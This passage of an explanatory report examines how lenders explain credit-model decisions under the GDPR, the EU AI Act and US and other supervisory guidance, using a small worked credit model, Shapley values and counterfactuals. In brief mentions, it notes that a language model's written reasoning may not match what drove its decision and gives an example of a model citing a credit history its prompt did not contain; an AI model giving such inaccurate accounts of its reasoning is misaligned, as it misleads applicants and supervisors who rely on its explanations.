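- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

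To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Viennese court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must give it in a concise and intelligible form, even if its calculations are complex. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The Viennese court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62).

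The word "actually" rules out some convenient explanations. The CJEU said that if Dun & Bradstreet had produced one profile for the phone company and sent CK a different one, it had to explain how it obtained the phone company's profile. By the same reasoning, a bank couldn't explain a refusal by describing a simpler model that happens to make the same decisions.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. An authority can demand the information needed to check the explanation in a lender's letter.

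The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. This limit affects many loans, because the banks in the ECB's workshops mostly used credit models to support human decisions. But a lender can't assume that involving another decision-maker removes the duty to explain. In CK's case, the company that calculated the score had that duty, although a different company refused the contract.

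### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision wasn't fully automated. Under Article 86, people can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain what role the system played in a decision that harmed them, and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. For a loan, the bank has to give the explanation, even if it bought the model from another company. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, says the supplier must give the bank the information it needs in the system's instructions for use.

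The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives for most of the Act. Nine days before that date, the EU published amendments that postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments do not change it or its date.

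Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The supplier's duty to provide instructions has been postponed too. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Commission expected to publish its final guidelines on classification by the end of the year. Under the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved.

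Some credit models may be exempt even after that date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design later changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), such a change triggers all the high-risk rules. A bank that kept its old model might not have to give an explanation under Article 86, while a competitor with a new model would. The GDPR would still apply to both.

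### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU did not use the term, but a statement that different data would have led to a different result is a counterfactual explanation. To find one, a program looks for a record x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's record x and that the bank would approve. For the small model, this means

minimise d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) ≤ −1.5

where s is the score and d measures the size of the change. With yes/no inputs, a simple choice for d is the number of inputs that change. Applicant A's record can change in seven ways.

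| Change to Applicant A's record | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | −2.2 | approve |
| No delinquency | −0.8 | decline |
| Older file | −1.2 | decline |
| Low utilisation and no delinquency | −3.0 | approve |
| Low utilisation and older file | −2.2 | approve |
| No delinquency and older file | −2.0 | approve |
| All three | −3.0 | approve |

Five of these changes lead to approval, but only two have no unnecessary parts: low utilisation alone, and an older file together with no delinquency. The refusal had two sufficient reasons, high utilisation with delinquency and high utilisation with a young file, and each of these two changes removes both.

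The leading reason in an attribution may not be the change that would reverse the decision. When the bank compares Applicant A with the clean record, the leading reason is utilisation, and lowering it would get the loan approved. But when the bank compares A with an approved applicant whose only problem is high utilisation, the leading reason is file age, followed by delinquency. A would still be refused if only the file were older. Lowering utilisation is the only single change that would get A approved, and it is not among the reasons this comparison gives.

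Correcting both listed reasons would get A approved, because A's record would then match the approved applicant's. The same is true of any approved reference, as long as the list includes every difference that matters. If a notice lists only one reason, or four out of 23, correcting what it lists might not lead to approval.

Counterfactuals are more useful when they include amounts. Suppose U in the small model is the fraction of the limit in use, and Applicant A owes $10,000 on a $10,000 limit. With a delinquency and a young file, the score is −2.2 + 2.2U, which falls to the cutoff when U is about 0.318, so A would have to owe no more than about $3,180 to meet it. Without the delinquency, the score would be −3 + 2.2U, and A could owe up to about $6,800.

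So A could pay off about $6,820 now, or pay off about $3,200 and wait until the missed payments no longer count as recent. Which change is smaller depends on how the distance d weighs dollars against months, which the model doesn't determine. Choosing d is as much a judgement as choosing the reference for Shapley values. A lender could choose d so that the counterfactual mentions the least awkward input.

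The search must also consider only changes that are possible for the applicant. A file gets older only with time, and one change may cause others. If A opened a second card to raise the total limit, utilisation would fall, but the application could add an inquiry and the new account would lower the average account age.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with a single run. However, it shows only what the model would have done at the time if the applicant's record had been different. An applicant who later makes the change may still be declined, because the bank may have a new model or cutoff by then.

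### Which technique fits which duty?

Applied to Applicant A, each technique helps with some of these duties and leaves another question open.

| Technique | What it gives for Applicant A | Where it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Utilisation 1.6, delinquency 0.8, young file 0.6 | Ranking US reasons and key factors | What would reverse the refusal |
| Interaction values | 1.2 for utilisation with a young file | Explaining the logic under the GDPR | How to rank the two inputs separately |
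| Sufficient reasons | Utilisation with delinquency; utilisation with a young file | Stating the rule behind a refusal | How far the score was from the cutoff |
| Counterfactuals | Low utilisation; or an older file and no delinquency | The statement suggested by the CJEU | How much each input added to the score |
| Record of the whole process | Which model, rule or person ended the application | Explaining the system's role under Article 86 | Why the model gave its score |

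Shapley values suit the FCRA best, because it requires factors to be ranked by their effect on a score. But a ranking based on them can still violate the statute. In the two-input model where delinquency alone determined the score, the young file received all the attribution even though it did not adversely affect that individual's score. ECOA requires the reasons for the lender's action, which may be unrelated to the score if, for example, a bankruptcy rule ended the application.

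A counterfactual alone may not satisfy ECOA. For example, "We would have approved you with lower card balances" gives one factor but omits two others that counted against Applicant A in the model. A counterfactual may not satisfy the GDPR either, because the CJEU also said, in paragraph 61, that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A bank would be safer if it also listed those data.

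A full trace is the wrong thing to send an applicant. The 300 paths through an ensemble, or an attribution graph of a neural network, are close to the description of every step that the CJEU found insufficient. The bank can use such a trace to check its explanation before sending it. A surrogate model is readable, but it describes a procedure the bank did not apply. A language model's written reasoning has the same problem if it doesn't match what drove the decision.

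For the small model, one short letter could cover most of what these laws require: "We used an automated credit model. It counted three things against you: you are using most of your credit limit, you recently missed payments, and your credit history is short. We would have approved your application if your card balances had been low, or if your history had been longer and you had not recently missed payments." If staff had also influenced the decision, the letter would have to explain that too.

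The bank can write this letter without Shapley values because it can list every input and try every change. With 23 inputs, there would be more than eight million possible changes, even if each input could take only two values. The bank would then have to choose a few reasons and a few counterfactuals, and Applicant A couldn't tell what the bank had left out.

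## What do bank supervisors expect, and can complex models meet it?

A bank supervisor can ask for the model itself, the records of how the bank built it and the results of its tests, none of which Applicant A will ever see. Supervisors examine these as part of model risk management, which covers how a bank builds, validates, documents and monitors its models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions based on their output. A bank could give every refused applicant accurate reasons while its model underestimates the risk of thousands of approved loans.

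### Where explanations come into model risk management

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few mention explainability by name, but they include duties that a bank can't carry out unless somebody understands the model.

Developers have to record a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. For the small credit model, they would have to explain why a young file adds 1.2 to the score when utilisation is high and nothing otherwise. A neural network's developers can describe its design and training data just as easily, but may have no such reasons to record, because nobody chose the interactions it learned.

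Validators then assess whether the model is suitable and conceptually sound. They also compare its predictions with what happened, which the US agencies call outcomes analysis. A model with accurate predictions still needs an explanation, because the bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to. The small model declines everyone who has both high utilisation and a young file. Unless the bank lends to some of these people anyway, no new loan can show whether the 1.2 is right. If the figure were far too high, the bank would go on refusing creditworthy people, and its repayment records would not reveal the error. A validator has to judge that term from older data and from whether it makes sense, which requires knowing that the model contains it.

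The US agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Under the earlier US guidance, from 2011, business staff had to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs didn't make sense. A lending manager might ask why two applicants with equally short histories got very different scores. The developers of the small model could answer in a sentence, but a network's developers would first have to measure the interaction.

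Once a model is in use, the bank monitors whether changes in its products, customers or markets have made the model less reliable. It can track attributions as well as scores, but attributions can change even when the model hasn't. In the invented training set, 40 of the 100 people have young files, and the interventional Shapley value for Applicant A's young file is 0.54. Suppose 70 of the next 100 applicants have young files, including 25 of the 40 applicants with high utilisation. With these applicants as the reference group, the value falls to 0.27. A bank that wants to detect changes in its model therefore has to keep the reference group fixed.

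Banks apply all these procedures more strictly to models they rate as riskier, and a model's complexity raises its risk rating. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) treats a lack of explainability as one source of complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

### Five limitations of the tools

A bank with a complex model must meet these expectations largely through post hoc techniques. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of these techniques, each with a counterpart in the examples and experiments already described.

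| Limitation | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation misrepresents the model's decision | LIME's numbers for Applicant A can add up to 3.4 when the difference is 3.0 |
| Instability | A small change in the record transforms the explanation | One more month of history ends the "young file" mark, and its 0.6 disappears |
| Failure to generalise | An explanation doesn't hold for a broader population | A young file adds 1.2 at high utilisation but nothing at low utilisation |
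| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | Two different pairs of reasons for Applicant A each win one published test |
| Misleading interpretations | A wrong explanation looks plausible | A language model cites a credit history that its prompt did not contain |

Not all of these are faults in the technique. When Applicant A's file stops being young, the score falls by 1.2, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. A supervisor who tests explanations for stability should also check whether the score changed. Ground truth is also lacking partly because the question is imprecise. As Shanklin and colleagues argued, one can test a claim such as "these inputs are enough for a refusal", but not a bare list of inputs.

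### Can a network's output be attributed to its inputs?

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, an overarching requirement is that a bank can explain how an AI model arrived at an outcome. They think deep networks may be unable to meet a strict version of this requirement. They write that nobody can "conclusively attribute" such a network's output to particular combinations of inputs, because thousands of parameters interact in non-linear ways.

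This is wrong as a statement about calculation. If a neural network gives exactly the same scores as the small credit model, a bank can run it on all eight possible records and calculate the interactions exactly. Compared with the clean record, Applicant A again gets 1.0 for utilisation, 0.8 for delinquency and 1.2 for utilisation with a young file, which add up to 3.0. Only one set of numbers reproduces all eight scores if each combination of marks has one number and an applicant's score is −3 plus the numbers for every combination they have. The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so the number of parameters doesn't matter.

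The word "conclusively" is easier to defend. If the bank starts instead from the approved applicant whose only mark is high utilisation, delinquency gets 0.8 and the young file gets 1.2 by itself. Both calculations are exact, but this one assigns the 1.2 to one input and the other assigns it to two. This ambiguity arises even in the small model, which has only a constant and three weights, so it is not specific to deep networks. A supervisor who rejected networks for this reason would also have to reject the additive models with pairwise terms that people can read from a chart.

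Size does create a practical problem. With 23 yes/no inputs, a computer can work through every combination for a small network, but the result is too long for anyone to read. For a language model given a long application, researchers can only estimate the most important combinations. The model's replies to the same application also vary, so a bank would have to explain the probability of a refusal instead of a single reply.

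If a model has interactions, no bank could meet a demand for the one true attribution of its output. A supervisor can still ask for an exact answer to a fully specified question, such as the Shapley values of the log odds of default, measured against a specified group of approved applicants. The bank could then show which of its conclusions hold under other reasonable choices of method, output scale and comparison group.

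### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models.

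Under SR 26-2, a validator can assess conceptual soundness by evaluating the theory behind a model. For some models, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. These methods suit boosted trees and neural networks, which learn patterns without starting from a theory of why people default. But benchmarking can't replace an explanation. The scorecard −3 + 1.0U + 0.8D + 0.6Y makes the same eight decisions as the small model, so a validator who compared only decisions would find no difference. Comparing predicted probabilities would reveal a difference, but not that an interaction causes it.

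The agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank with no interpretability measures therefore breaks no rule, but the agencies could act against it if a model it doesn't understand produces bad loans or inaccurate notices.

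The OCC also rescinded both its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and the 2021 model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. The booklet had been more direct about explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it called for a decision on whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use when the model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate.

SR 26-2 excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a lender declines applicants with an open bankruptcy by rule, scores the rest with boosted trees, and has a language model write the letters. Only the boosted trees clearly fall under the guidance, although an error in any of the three could make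 the stated reasons wrong. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for everything outside the guidance through their own risk management.

The OCC (2026) announced in its bulletin on the change that the agencies would "in the near future" request information about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers have to sort out many AI concerns for themselves.

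### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" in the framework for what US law calls artificial intelligence, not just for very advanced systems. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems.

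Examiners are to focus more on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it than on its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a language model that refuses loans by itself needs closer attention than one that rewords reasons a loan officer has already checked.

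Explainability is one of several factors a bank may use to rate a system's risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Others include whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. The law firm adds that the OCC's framework sets no new requirements for banks but shows what examiners may ask about.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve now use routine examinations to ask banks about AI governance, vendors and ways to shut systems down, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. A bank may therefore have to explain a system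 to an examiner even though no federal guidance on model risk covers that system.

### What other authorities ask for

In its May 2023 principles, the PRA defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and expects banks to tell a model's users about its merits and limitations. A list of Shapley values would meet that expectation only if the bank also explained what the values leave out, such as that the young file counts against Applicant A only because A's utilisation is high.

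Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) went further in its 2023 draft of guideline E-23, asking validators to make sure relevant stakeholders could understand a model. Approving a network on its accuracy alone would not have met that standard. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year left to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

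The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) gives banks more flexibility. Its guidelines let institutions adopt different approaches in proportion to their risk profiles, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). In 2024, MAS observed a general lack of established methods for explaining the output of generative AI. Under its separate principles on fairness and transparency, customers should be able to ask about AI decisions that affect them, appeal and request a review.

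The European Banking Authority has suggested that banks avoid unnecessary complexity when they use machine learning to calculate capital requirements. In the EU, banks' own models for this purpose also have to give "plausible and intuitive" results. The Dutch authorities have pointed out that AI can produce unintuitive estimates that turn out to be better than those of traditional models. Similarly, the penalty for a long credit history in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation looked like a mistake but was accurate. A supervisor who sees such a pattern in a real model can't tell from an attribution whether it reflects a real relationship or an accident of the data.

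### Models the bank did not build

A vendor may refuse to show a bank its code, training data or method. The authorities differ on what the bank should do then.

| Guidance | Treatment of vendor models |
|---|---|
| US, 2011 (replaced) | The bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking |
| Japan, 2021 | The bank may have to validate with the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates, 2022 | A model the bank does not fully understand is not fit for purpose |
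| US, 2026 | The usual principles apply, and sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance |

Sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output, can reveal a great deal. If a vendor kept the formula of the small credit model secret, a bank that could run the model would still get every score in eight runs. But the bank couldn't learn from those runs whether the 1.2 rests on thousands of defaults or on a handful. For that, it would need the vendor's data or credible evidence about them.

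The UAE rule gives vendors a strong reason to disclose such things, since otherwise they lose the sale. But "fully understood", taken literally, could exclude almost any language model and perhaps proprietary credit scores. The US and Japanese approaches are easier to comply with, but they can leave a bank with a model whose weaknesses only the vendor knows. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used because third parties had supplied the models.

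Language models make the problem worse, because few banks can afford to develop their own. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a bank may never find out how such a model was trained, which may limit the model to low-risk activities. The EU's code of practice for developers of general AI models helps somewhat, since it includes a form for documenting them. A vendor can also update its model after the bank has validated it, and existing guidelines don't make clear which updates require a new review.

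On 11 September 2026, US agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and the guidance is not yet final.

### What banks use now

The most widely used explanation techniques in the UK survey were feature importance and SHAP. Some European banks told the European Banking Authority that they also used counterfactual explanations. These surveys show which tools banks use, but not whether anyone checks the results against the model. A bank that runs SHAP with its default settings would give the same answer as one that has justified its reference group.

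A few banks are looking inside their models. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (October 2026), Cesa and Cardona Castellanos interviewed quantitative analysts at Barclays about a method for monitoring AI through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal steps.

Supervisors have begun to test explanation tools themselves. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub launched Project Noor in August 2025 with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025). The BIS says the project will build prototypes of explanation techniques in a controlled setting because supervisors lack a common, practical guide. The partners planned to work with banks and AI companies over 12 months, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector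 on AI transparency project*. They do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so supervisors can't yet use Noor to decide which tools to trust.

### Should supervisors excuse a model that performs better?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors ask for several explanation methods, because one method is unlikely to serve everyone. The strictest standards would apply where a bank has to justify its decisions to customers or regulators, or where errors would have serious consequences. Supervisors could also require developers to show how much a complex model improves on a simpler one across a variety of scenarios.

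Their most contentious idea is a waiver for models that don't fully meet the standards. A model would qualify only if it were "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and fell only slightly short on explainability, and supervisors would also consider how risky its use was. In return, the bank would need safeguards, such as:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the outputs are stable and repeatable
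- continuous monitoring, stronger control of data and more human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it performs badly

The argument for waivers is that refusing a better model also does harm, because the lender then makes more mistakes about who will repay. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the new US guidance, SR 26-2, recognises this risk of not using models, whereas SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad ones.

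OSFI and the Global Risk Institute have noted that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones, and on credit data the difference is often small. A bank also measures performance mostly on people it lent to, so a complex model's advantage may not extend to applicants it refuses.

The safeguards are also weaker than they look. A credit model that relied on recovered amounts, which a lender knows only after a default, could pass every repeatability test and look exceptionally accurate before launch. A simple list of its most important inputs would reveal the flaw. Circuit breakers can react quickly to a jump in refusals, but a lender may take months or years to learn that it approved the wrong people. A waiver is easier to defend for uses such as detecting card fraud, where customers report many of the errors within weeks.

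Many banks may not have the necessary controls in place. FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, but only 18% said their banks had fully operational governance processes for AI models. One in ten said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, and 76% expected this within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the survey, and SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes banks as "racing toward" autonomous decisions. Executives who would consider less transparent AI might still reject a model they couldn't explain, but the 18% figure gives little support for waivers that depend on good governance.

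For US consumer loans, a waiver would achieve little, because lenders would still have a legal duty to give applicants accurate reasons. It could matter more for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to do this for credit risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement below that of the standard method. If the standard method required $100 million and the bank's model $60 million, a floor of 80% would make the bank hold $80 million. The floor would limit the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, but it would also halve the bank's saving, from $40 million to $20 million, even if the model were right.
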